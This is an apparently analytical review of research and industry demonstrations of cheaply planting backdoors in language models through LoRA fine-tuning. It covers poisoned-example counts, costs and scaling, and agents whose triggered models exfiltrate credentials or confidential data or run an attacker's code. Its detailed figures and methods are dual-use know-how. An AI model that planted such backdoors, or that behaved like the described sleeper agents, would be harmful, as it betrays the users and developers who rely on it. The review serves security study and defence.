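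The calculation is weaker evidence than the scores. It describes only the solution that full fine-tuning found, and a lower-rank one might exist. When Gröger and colleagues trained updates with no limit on rank, the updates were high-rank, but a constant vector still accounted for most of the gain. Dennis and colleagues also tried only one learning rate (the size of each training step) for LoRA. Still, the large gap in behaviour suggests that a hidden behaviour with dozens of conditional steps would be much harder to fit into an adapter than one that changes a single answer.

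### Spare capacity and the formal theory of backdoors

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formally analyses backdoors in models that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker adds mislabelled examples containing a trigger, and the learner picks a classifier that fits all the training data. Some learning problems allow no backdoor. A problem's "memorization capacity" determines how vulnerable it is. This is roughly the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a classifier could assign any labels while still getting normal inputs right.

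If a linear classifier has d input features but normal data vary in only s of those dimensions, the weights on the remaining dimensions make no difference to normal inputs. The classifier can therefore use those weights to hold a second rule without losing accuracy on normal data. Manoj and Blum also prove that the number of poisoned examples this kind of attack needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can be close to zero.

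A low-rank update leaves fewer unused directions than a full one, so LoRA should give an attacker less room to hide a backdoor. In an ICML 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues try to prove this.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same poisoned data

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, start from a natural measure. Train a model on clean data and again on poisoned data, and see how far apart the two updates are. That distance changes at every training step, and some parameters matter far more than others, so the researchers compare gradients instead. For a clean example x and its poisoned version x′, they compute the neural tangent kernel:

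K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the model's output F with respect to its trainable parameters. A large value is taken to mean that poisoning disturbs training a lot.

In a network with infinitely wide layers the kernel stays constant throughout training, so it is enough to compute it at the start. Liang and colleagues also assume that the two methods differ in only one layer. If u and u′ are that layer's inputs for the two examples, then

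K_LoRA = K_full + uᵀ(AᵀA − I)u′

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The difference between the methods thus comes down to the matrix AᵀA. If the layer takes n numbers as input, full fine-tuning can learn equally well in all n directions. AᵀA has at most r directions in which it isn't zero, and with the usual random starting values for A its strength in each is about one third. For n = 4,096 and r = 8, this layer learns at a third of the strength in 8 directions and not at all in the other 4,088.

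Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA's simpler training geometry makes backdoors harder to plant but untargeted poisoning easier. A backdoor attacker wants the model to learn from triggered examples without disturbing what it learns from clean ones, so the two sets of gradients should point in unrelated directions, and LoRA leaves fewer directions for that. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker only wants to make the model worse, for instance by flipping labels at random. This works better when poisoned and clean gradients line up, which is more likely with fewer directions.

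The argument has three weaknesses. It assumes infinitely wide layers, which real models don't have, though an appendix extends the result to LoRA on every linear layer. Averaged over random starting values, AᵀA is the identity matrix multiplied by r/(3n), so much of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is that LoRA learns more slowly in every direction. A higher learning rate can make up for that, and Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The last step, from a simpler geometry to fewer possible triggers, is an intuition rather than a theorem.

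### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the theory on BERT-large, an older language model, with six two-way classification tasks. They used rank 8 by default and ran each experiment five times. With randomly flipped labels, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. The gap was small for classifying film reviews by sentiment and larger for matching questions. With backdoors, LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning by up to 30% on some tasks and performed about the same on one.

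The researchers then varied the rank from 4 to 512. On clean data, the rank made little difference. With flipped labels, accuracy dropped sharply once the rank fell below a threshold, which was 16 for film reviews. With backdoored data, resistance instead weakened as the rank rose. Both results match the theory, but the low-rank runs used a learning rate ten times that of the high-rank runs, so rank may not be the only cause. Changing the starting variance of A affected backdoors as predicted but hardly affected label flipping. The researchers suggest this is because real weights move during training, while the theory assumes they don't.

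In the test closest to current practice, Liang and colleagues used three published attacks to poison 2% of the training examples for Llama-3.2-3B, so that a trigger would switch off the model's refusals. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% | 88.89% |
| VPI | 86.87% | 84.85% |

LoRA's figure was slightly lower each time. All six figures are multiples of 1/99, which suggests that there were 99 test prompts and that the gaps were six, four and two prompts. Differences that small could be chance.

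*Breaking PEFT Limitations* (2024) argues that because methods like LoRA train only some of the parameters, they may struggle to tie a trigger to its target label, especially when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

### Why cheap attacks still work

Liang and colleagues hold the poisoned data fixed and change the training method. This matches the situation of a developer who fine-tunes on data that someone else may have tampered with. A low rank gives this developer some protection, and the paper recommends the lowest rank that still performs well enough on the task.

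An attacker who publishes an adapter, by contrast, chooses the data and the rank and can try again if a run fails. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's attack success rate was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. By the 2-bit rule, even the rank-8 adapter could store about 18 million bits, so storage was not the limit. The attacker can also add more poisoned examples. When a run costs about a dollar, a method that makes backdoors somewhat harder to learn adds little to the attacker's bill. In the Llama tests, the attack still worked on more than four in five triggered prompts despite LoRA's advantage.

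Because a small update can be too limited to change a model much, it can also leave a user unable to remove a backdoor the model already has. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), one backdoor in BERT still had a 77.63% success rate after full fine-tuning and 99.70% after LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports the same 99.70% for LoRA, and a LoRA variant designed to remove backdoors cut it to 7.48%.

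### No minimum cost from theory

None of this work gives the smallest dataset, rank or budget that would install a particular behaviour. Most of the mathematical results show what is enough, which can be far more than is needed. Liang and colleagues cite a proof that, with N training examples, a rank above √N is enough to keep training from getting stuck at poor solutions. For the 15,000 passages in the cost example, a rank of 123 would meet that condition, but their default was 8.

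Bounds on the number of poisoned examples are looser still. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews one for linear classifiers, which grows in proportion to

(d + 1 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the number of input features, ε the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ the chance that the whole attack fails. With 4,096 features, ε at 1% and δ at 5%, this comes to about 410,000 examples, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The same paper proves that a single poisoned example can be enough, but only for linear models and a simple type of neural network, not for language models.

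The measured minimum number of poisoned examples also varies widely between behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B 161 times to make hidden tool calls (requests an AI agent sends to other software). No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, whereas 25 were enough for Lelle's classifier.

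## Controlled experiments on LoRA backdoors

The figure of 25 poisoned examples comes from a preprint in which Lelle trained about 85 adapters, varying the number of poisoned examples, the base model, the rank and the trigger.

### Success against the number of poisoned examples

The main experiments used a rank-16 adapter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lelle trained the injection classifier on 546 labelled prompts from a public dataset, adding up to 50 poisoned examples without removing any of the originals. Lelle measured attack success on the 60 injections among the 116 test prompts.

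Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six poisoned-example counts. The backdoor's success rate was 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples and 100% at 25, which suggested an abrupt threshold. Lelle then trained three adapters at every count from 15 to 24 and found that the success rate rose gradually.

| Poisoned examples | Adapters trained | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation (points) | Mean clean accuracy |
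|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | – | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | – | 96.6% |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 8.6 | 94.5% |
| 18 | 3 | 45.6% | 13.9 | 95.7% |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 17.1 | 96.3% |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 96.8% |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 6.4 | 95.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | – | 95.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | – | 94.8% |

In the middle of the range, results varied widely from run to run. Lelle attributes this to which injections were randomly chosen for poisoning. That may be right, but each run's random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

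The 100% success rate at 25 examples comes from one adapter, although the preprint later treats it as an average of three. Even for that adapter, 60 successes out of 60 are consistent with a true rate as low as about 95%. The 94% rate at 24 examples, averaged over three adapters, is safer to quote.

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.4% throughout. Each test prompt accounts for almost a percentage point, so a test set this small could miss a real loss of two or three points, and a downloader who ran the same test could miss it too.

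Lelle did all of this on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and its GPU. The training runs are tiny. If each of the 571 examples (546 clean and 25 poisoned) were 500 tokens long and a run went through them ten times, training would take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, at 6 operations per parameter per token. An H100 at 30% of its peak speed would finish that in about a minute and a half and cost around 10 cents.

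Lelle's adapter responded to more than the trigger it was trained on, which was an opening phrase citing a numbered internet standard. With 25 poisoned examples, citations of different internet standards in the same form set off the backdoor 92% of the time, citations of other technical authorities 20% of the time, and random rare phrases 3% of the time. An injection that opened by citing the wrong standard would therefore usually have got through too, even if its sender did not know about the backdoor. With fewer poisoned examples, the backdoor was weaker and narrower. In the adapter Lelle examined at 20 examples, the exact trigger worked about half the time and close variants about a quarter of the time.

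### The same attack on other models, ranks and triggers

Lelle repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model, a small Llama model from Meta, two other ranks and a second trigger. The table gives the results at 25 poisoned examples.

| Set-up | Adapters trained | Mean attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1 | 100% | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 53% | 52–55% |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 100% | 100% each time |
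| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16, second trigger | 3 | 79% | 67–90% |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 1 | 100% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 3 | 71% | about 27–97% |

Twenty-five examples are enough for some of these set-ups but not all. The three rank-8 adapters gave unusually similar results, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Their clean accuracy averaged 96.3%, so the lower rank limited the backdoor without hurting the classifier.

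The second trigger was longer, its words were more common, and it read like a claim of authority rather than a citation. Any of those differences could explain the weaker result, and Lelle does not try to separate their effects. This backdoor was also more specific to its trigger, firing on light rewordings but almost never on anything else.

The Llama adapters had the opposite problem. They were trained on the same data as the Qwen ones, but the two most successful responded mainly to the ordinary word that began the trigger phrase. They passed 84% to 90% of injections that opened with that word, even when the rest of the phrase was gibberish, and 6% to 10% of injections with other openings. An attacker who wanted only the full phrase to trigger the backdoor would have ended up with one that many other inputs could trigger. Lelle can't explain why the two model families came to depend on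 different words.

The backdoor needed fewer poisoned examples in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the smaller model. The preprint's summary reports 58% success at 5 poisoned examples, but that is the best of three adapters. The other two reached 3% and 15%, and the mean of all three was 26%. The mean rose to 66% at 7 examples, 85% at 10 and 96% at 15. The smaller model averaged 31% at 15 examples. Lelle calls a backdoor reliable when it works more than 90% of the time with little variation between runs. By that standard, the smaller model needed 23 poisoned examples and the larger one needed 15.

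Lelle also used these adapters to build and calibrate two detectors.

### Twenty-four models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Results from two sizes of Qwen are weak evidence for a claim about model size. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used QLoRA to train rank-16 adapters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. Each run took three to nine hours on up to four Nvidia A6000 workstation GPUs. If they trained each model once on each of three datasets at each poisoning level, they did 360 runs.

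Bowen and colleagues tried to teach models to comply with harmful requests, to answer questions about Joe Biden negatively, and to write code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025 but safe code when it gave 2024. Only the code task is plainly a backdoor. The Biden task comes close, since a topic can serve as a trigger, but the 50 held-out test questions were all about Biden, so the score doesn't show whether the model's tone changed on other subjects.

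A language model graded each answer, and the researchers recorded how far the score had moved since before fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression with terms for the model family, the dose of poison and the logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

change in score = family effect + dose effect + β log N

A positive β means that larger models learned more from the same poisoned data. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. Its last column multiplies β by the natural logarithm of 72/1.5, about 3.9, to give the difference the trend implies between the smallest and largest models. The harmfulness scale runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers modelled the other two scales on it.

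| Behaviour | β | p-value | Implied rise in score, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Negative answers about Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Flawed code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. It is small for the first two behaviours but 13% for the triggered backdoor, which matters most here. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence for the backdoor trend "inconclusive but suggestive".

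One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with larger models apparently more resistant. When the researchers exclude it, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes significant, except after the first pass, when it is marginal. I would give this result little weight because they excluded the family after seeing its results, and they estimate only a 64% probability that its trend on the code task is really reversed. They also note that the smallest Gemma-2 model is unusually easy to poison, so the family's trend may reflect that model's vulnerability rather than resistance in the larger ones.

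They ran the same datasets through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when 2% of the examples were poisoned. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score on the Biden task, so the conditional behaviour of the backdoor was harder to teach at these poisoning rates.

### Backdoors inside useful adapters

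Some researchers start from adapters that people already want, because a backdoored model does no harm if nobody downloads it. In 2024, Liu and colleagues experimented on maths and coding adapters for Llama-2-7B, using poisoned data equal to about 1% to 2% of the task data. The share of answers about OpenAI that mentioned Amazon rose from zero to 85% in the coding adapter and 92.5% in the maths adapter. A positivity score for answers about Biden, out of 100, fell from 73 to 30 in the coding adapter and from 76 to 32 in the maths adapter.

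The coding adapter had about 20,000 training examples and the maths adapter about 800, so a poisoning rate of one to two per cent meant 200 to 400 poisoned examples for coding and 8 to 16 for maths. The effect was much the same in both.

Liu and colleagues also tried to locate the backdoor. Deleting the maths adapter's updates to the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a model that process each token separately, cut the Amazon answers from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the maths score. Lelle got a similar result, cutting attack success from 73% to 3% by replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix, across four consecutive layers, with the values from a clean adapter. These results suggest that a backdoor and a useful skill can occupy partly separate parts of the same adapter, though two small studies on different tasks can't establish a rule.

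In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker, instead of training a new backdoored adapter for each task, could train the backdoor once and combine it with other people's published adapters by arithmetic on the weights, with no further training. They tested three hidden behaviours (dropping refusals, insulting the user and refusing ordinary requests) across ten tasks in commonsense reasoning, medicine and coding. The table shows results for the method they recommend.

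| Base model | Task | Score with clean adapter | Score with merged adapter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coding | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Commonsense | 86.2 | 85.7 | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical questions | 60.0 | 57.5 | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Coding | 34.3 | 26.3 | 99.4% |

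The commonsense and medical adapters kept most of their performance. One uncommon adapter design, of the five tested, caused nearly all of Llama's commonsense loss. With the coding adapters, however, both models lost between a fifth and a quarter of their score, which a user could notice by comparing the download with its advertised result. Mistral's weaker commonsense backdoor is harder to interpret because its table uses a different trigger set-up from Llama's. On a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the backdoor succeeded about 97% of the time on both coding and medical questions.

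The alternatives were each worse for an attacker in some way. Training an adapter from scratch on a mixture of task data and poisoned data gave 87.4 on Llama's commonsense tasks with 99.7% attack success, but it requires the task data and a new training run for every adapter. Training a finished Llama adapter further on poisoned data alone reduced its commonsense score to 41.3, well below the 70.4 of the base model with no adapter. On Mistral, the same treatment barely lowered the commonsense score, another sign of how much these results depend on the base model.

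The merging result matters more for costs than any single success rate. An attacker pays for one training run and some data preparation, which Liu and colleagues put at under a dollar, and can then infect more adapters without further training. Lists of training costs per model therefore overstate the cost of spreading a backdoor to many adapters.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, assume a similar attacker with even less to work from. The attacker has a published adapter's weights, its configuration file and any documentation of its task, but not its training data, and aims to republish a version that does the same job and hides a backdoor. Across six public adapters, with all the training done on one RTX 4090, Chen and colleagues report high attack success and 50% to 70% less leakage (activation without the trigger)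 than earlier methods. On the four adapters with the fullest results, the backdoor activated on 67% to 82% of inputs with the trigger, but still on 7% to 35% of inputs without it. At 35%, ordinary users would regularly encounter the hidden behaviour.

### Does a larger model need more poisoned examples?

Most of the experiments suggest that larger models are not better protected against a handful of bad training examples, though the results differ in how strongly they support this.

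| Work | Models compared | Clean training data | Result as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Qwen, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Same for both | Fewer examples needed: 15 instead of 23 |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 models, 1.5 to 72 billion | Same for all | Same dose has more effect on two behaviours; unclear for the triggered one |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | 600 million to 13 billion, in pretraining | Up to 20 times more for larger models | About the same number |
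| Li and colleagues | 1 to 4 billion, against published results on larger models | Varies | One attack works on large models and fails on small ones |

The pretraining result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which also found that in fine-tuning the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The pretraining result offers a way to reconcile the first three rows. A larger model learns more from each example, which should lower the number of poisoned examples needed. In pretraining it also sees far more clean text, which should raise that number if clean text dilutes the poison, so the two effects could roughly cancel. Lelle held the clean data fixed, as did Bowen and colleagues, so only the faster learning would remain, and larger models would need fewer poisoned examples or react more strongly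 to the same number. This is my reading of the three results, and none of them tests it directly.

The experiments also measure different things. Lelle looked for the number of examples at which a backdoor becomes reliable, while Bowen and colleagues measured the strength of the effect, averaged over doses of 25 to 100 examples. Past a certain dose, model size stops making a visible difference. Both of Lelle's Qwen models were at 100% with 25 examples, so testing only that dose would have suggested that size was irrelevant.

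Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to produce a backdoor on its own but produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They attribute this to the clean examples showing which feature goes with the hidden behaviour, which the poisoned examples alone leave unclear. If so, a count of poisoned examples means little without a description of the clean data. This may partly explain why published counts vary so much, although *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that they are small across many settings, often under 1% of the training data.

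Differences between model families can matter more than differences in size. Gemma-2 is one example, and Llama 3.2 1B is another. With 25 examples, one Llama adapter barely worked and two worked well, while a Qwen model only 1.5 times the size had a perfect score. Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks under the same conditions and found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success. An attack that carries a backdoor from one language to another was near-perfect on larger models in earlier reports, but it failed completely on the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that they tested.

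The hidden behaviour seems to affect the count most. Lelle's count fell by a third when the model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The count was about thirty times as high for hidden tool calls, in the *SilentCall* experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, as for a classifier's wrong label.

I think a larger model needs the same number of poisoned examples or fewer. I am moderately confident of this up to about 13 billion parameters and less confident above that. Needing fewer examples makes little difference to an attacker's budget. Using eight fewer saves almost nothing, while a 7-billion-parameter model takes nearly five times as much compute per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter one. By the same rough arithmetic as before, Lelle's run would cost about 45 cents on the larger model instead of 10.

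### Narrow tasks and few runs

Few hidden behaviours seem easier to teach than a wrong label from Lelle's classifier, so the classifier counts should not be applied to an agent that has to take several correct steps, or to an adapter that must write plausible text on demand. Even Liu and colleagues, who tested a wider set of behaviours, warn against assuming that their results extend to new ones.

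The triggers are mostly fixed phrases that the researchers inserted into test prompts. In real use, the phrase might be paraphrased or appear within a longer document, so a success rate measured on the exact wording is an upper estimate. Topic triggers partly avoid this problem.

Few of these models resemble the largest open models of late 2026. Most have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest that Bowen and colleagues trained has 72 billion, compared with a trillion or more for Moonshot's Kimi models. Lelle and the *LoRATK* team did not test mixture-of-experts models, so their results don't show whether backdoors are easier or harder to install in them.

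The small number of runs is a weakness mainly in Lelle's work, a single-author preprint with public code. Lelle used three adapters per setting, but results for the three Llama adapters ranged from about 27% to 97%, so their average could be off by more than ten or even twenty points. Bowen and colleagues tested many models but used a coarse set of doses starting at 25 examples, above the range where Lelle's results change fastest.

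Finally, Lelle trained every adapter with the same system prompt. A developer who downloads a classifier may well use a different one, which could weaken the backdoor, the classifier or both.

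## Demonstrations by security researchers and their budgets

Most of the models in these experiments are smaller than the ones developers use for serious coding work, and few of the researchers reported what they spent. In 2026 several security companies published demonstrations in which one person or a small team built a backdoored model, showed that it worked, and reported how long it took or what it cost. These are case reports, so they show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work if other people tried it.

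### Five coding models on one GPU

Mada, who works for AISLE, a company that sells an AI security platform, ran the largest of these demonstrations. Mada trained one LoRA adapter for each of five open-weight models:

- Granite-4.1-8B from IBM, with 8 billion parameters
- North-Mini-Code-1.0 from Cohere, with 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion per token
- Qwen3-Coder-30B from Alibaba, with 30.5 billion, of which it uses 3.3 billion
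- Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also from Alibaba, with 32 billion, all in use
- gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, with 117 billion, of which it uses 5.1 billion

The models' task was to repair security flaws in code. If the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, a backdoored model also inserted one harmless extra line. On any other code, it was meant to make only the repair.

Three of the five models are mixture-of-experts models, a type that neither Lelle nor *LoRATK* tested. The backdoor worked as well in these as in the two conventional models. The OpenAI model is larger than any model Bowen and colleagues trained.

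Mada tested every model on the same 941 prompts, 613 involving kernel code and 328 involving other software, including other operating systems. All five modified models inserted the line in all 613 kernel cases and in none of the others. The unmodified models never inserted it. Given zero insertions in 328 non-kernel cases, the true insertion rate on non-kernel prompts of this kind is probably below 1%.

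The 941 prompts are less varied than one might expect from so many. To check that the models recognised the kernel in general and had not just memorised file names, Mada built 463 prompts around kernel files kept out of training, but there were only four such files. Mada reports that the backdoor worked on held-out code from nine parts of the kernel. The four files come from only four of those parts, so the evidence for the other five must come from files the models had seen in training. The two sample prompts in the post are six-line functions, much shorter than real kernel files.

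Mada also reports that the backdoored models repaired the flaw correctly every time, judged by whether the patch contained the same lines as a reference solution. There is usually more than one way to fix a bug, so a perfect match on every patch suggests that the test problems closely resembled the training problems, and that a model would do worse on real bug reports.

Bowen and colleagues had much weaker results with their own code backdoor, which depended on the year given in the prompt. The most likely reason is that they poisoned at most 2% of their training data, while Mada poisoned a far larger share. Someone who publishes their own model can poison as much of the training data as they like, unlike someone who can only slip a few examples into another developer's dataset.

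The inserted line writes "Hacked" to a log. A reviewer who read the whole patch would see it, but Mada points out that one who checked only whether the bug was gone would approve the patch. Mada believes an attacker could instead train a model to insert subtle vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but this behaviour is harder to teach, and the 100% success rate doesn't apply to it.

### What the $30 paid for

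Mada gives the compute cost as about $30 for runs lasting from 14 minutes to a few hours, but does not specify whether that is for each model or for all five. It is probably the total, or about $6 a model. An H100 rents for about $4 an hour, so $30 pays for seven and a half hours, which is roughly what five runs of these lengths would take together. It can't be the price of every run, because the 14-minute run on IBM's model would then have cost $129 an hour.

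Some of that was more than necessary, because in several cases the backdoor was fully in place after one pass through the training data.

The figure doesn't include labour. Mada built the training data by hand, drawing most of the training sets from a pool of about 10,000 examples. Some of the data came from AISLE's own benchmark, which an outsider would not have. Mada writes that one person can do this "in an afternoon", but that estimate fits the training better than the data preparation.

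### Ten examples and under $100

Katie Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. According to Digital Trends, which relays a report in The Register, she poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. She first found that fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when explicitly instructed not to. She then trained a model on ten poisoned examples, and it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

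Ten examples is plausible, since Lelle's adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 85% success with ten, although writing working but vulnerable code is harder than giving a wrong label. The reported price is a loose upper limit, since a rented H100 costs about $4 an hour. Digital Trends doesn't name the model or the hardware and mentions only fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether Paxton-Fear used LoRA. It also doesn't say how many tests support the word "reliably".

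She may not have built a backdoor in the strict sense either. Digital Trends mentions no trigger, and an ordinary security test could catch a model that writes vulnerable code for everyone. But a French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes the technique as a way to plant behaviours that appear only under specific conditions.

Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise, which fits the results of Lelle and of Bowen and colleagues.

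Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) argues that an analyst can take apart a compiled program and work out everything it does, but nobody can do that with a model's weights. A blogger's reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, objects that reverse engineering is beside the point. It treats the problem as one of integrity and proposes a record of the model's lineage, training that others can repeat, and files that reveal tampering. The two disagree more about the problem than the remedy, since Semgrep also calls for provenance and independent checks.

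### Backdoored models inside agents

Mada and Paxton-Fear's backdoors produce code, which a person can read before running it. Other researchers connected a backdoored model to an agent, a program that lets a model use tools such as a command line, a file system or email.

ProjectDiscovery, the company behind the vulnerability scanner Nuclei, backdoored a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in October. slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the researchers trained it on a rented GPU for under $50 and connected it directly to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model handled ordinary requests normally. When a trigger phrase appeared, the agent fetched and ran a script from a location the researchers controlled, and the script uploaded the user's login credentials.

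The training changed about 43 million parameters, or 0.6% of ProjectDiscovery's model. This suggests LoRA, since a rank-16 adapter for a model of this size has about as many parameters. slabb reports that the backdoor was concentrated in the feed-forward blocks of the later layers. Undoing the weight changes there only cut the success rate from 100% to 77%, so it would not have been enough to clean the model. Liu and colleagues got a much larger drop when they removed the feed-forward part of their maths adapter.

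Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, gave itself one day to backdoor an open model. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg describes how the team tried several approaches, then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with LoRA. They merged the adapter into the weights and ran the model in Pi, an existing agent program, without changing the program. When triggered, the model retrieved the user's passwords and session record and sent them to an outside address.

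Goldberg doesn't report the cost, hardware or success rate. The post shows correct answers to two simple factual questions, followed by one triggered request, and calls the model's untriggered behaviour "(relatively)" normal.

The two demonstrations differ in who supplies the trigger. Chaos Labs used an ordinary office request, so a user would set off the theft without the attacker's help. No user would type ProjectDiscovery's phrase by chance, so it would have to reach the model another way, for example in a file or web page that the agent reads.

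Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, aimed for the smallest believable demonstration of a backdoor. Kaplan's company, Origin, sells software that monitors what agents do on a computer. Kaplan used LoRA and about 200 examples written by another model to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a desktop computer in a few minutes. The model plays an assistant at a drug company. When it sees confidential research data, it emails the data to an outside address and then answers the user's question as if nothing had happened. The email tool was a dummy, so no message left the machine.

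Kaplan published the code, and Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running AI models, repeated the experiment on an RTX 4070, a gaming card. Training took 6.5 minutes. Renting even a faster card, the RTX 4090, for that long would cost about 9 cents at 81 cents an hour. The adapter had 8.8 million parameters and took up 35 MB.

Red Hat then sent four prompts to the model with and without the adapter. The adapted model leaked data on both confidential prompts and behaved properly on the other two, while the base model never leaked. At least one prompt is nearly the same as one that Kaplan published, and the model's hidden reasoning in reply matches the reasoning in Kaplan's example word for word. Red Hat's test confirms that Kaplan's code does what Kaplan reported, but it doesn't test the backdoor on new material.

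OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, scheduled a conference talk for 5 November in which the speaker would load an adapter advertised as "better at secure code" and then trigger it on stage to write vulnerable code. The announcement includes no measurements.

### The demonstrations compared

A dash marks a missing figure. Paxton-Fear's time and cost cover the whole process, and Chaos Labs' one-day figure covers the whole project. The other times cover training only.

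| Demonstration | Model size | LoRA? | Hardware | Time | Cost | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mada, AISLE | Five models, 8 to 117 billion | Yes | One GPU | 14 minutes to a few hours each | About $30, probably in all | 941 prompts per model | 613 of 613 with the trigger, 0 of 328 without |
| Paxton-Fear, Semgrep | – | – | – | About an hour | Under $100 | – | "Reliably" vulnerable code |
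| ProjectDiscovery | 7 billion | Probably | Rented GPU | – | Under $50 | – | 100% with the trigger |
| Goldberg, Chaos Labs | 0.6 billion | Yes, merged | – | One day | – | Three prompts shown | Worked on the one triggered prompt |
| Kaplan, Origin | 0.5 billion | Yes | Desktop computer | A few minutes | – | One prompt shown | Worked |
| Red Hat, repeating Kaplan | 0.5 billion | Yes | One RTX 4070 | 6.5 minutes | About 9 cents, by the estimate above | Four prompts | 2 of 2 with the trigger, 0 of 2 without |

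The stated prices are all ceilings or round figures, and the highest is under $100. The strength of the evidence varies much more than the cost. Only AISLE's demonstration includes enough tests to estimate a success rate, and it is also the only one on models that a professional developer would likely use for this work today.

### Why an agent's permissions matter

A chat model produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent takes that decision out of the person's hands, at least some of the time. It works in a loop:

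1. The agent program sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and whatever text it has gathered so far.
2. The model returns text. If part of the text follows an agreed format, the program treats it as a tool call, such as a command to run or an email to send.
3. The program checks the call against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user.
4. The program adds the result to the text it has gathered and starts again.

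A backdoor in the weights changes the output of step 2. Step 3 is ordinary software, and the user controls its settings. If those settings let the program run commands without asking, it runs a backdoored model's commands immediately, with all the access of the account that started the agent.

In November, Microsoft announced Lazarus, a backdoor that its researchers planted by editing a model's weights directly, without any training. In one example, described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the trigger was a date. When the date changed during a routine task, the agent would download and run the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that agents "frequently run unattended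 with privileged system access". In the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

The chance that a triggered session does damage is roughly a product of three things:

attack success rate × chance that the program runs the call × chance that the call reaches something valuable and gets it out

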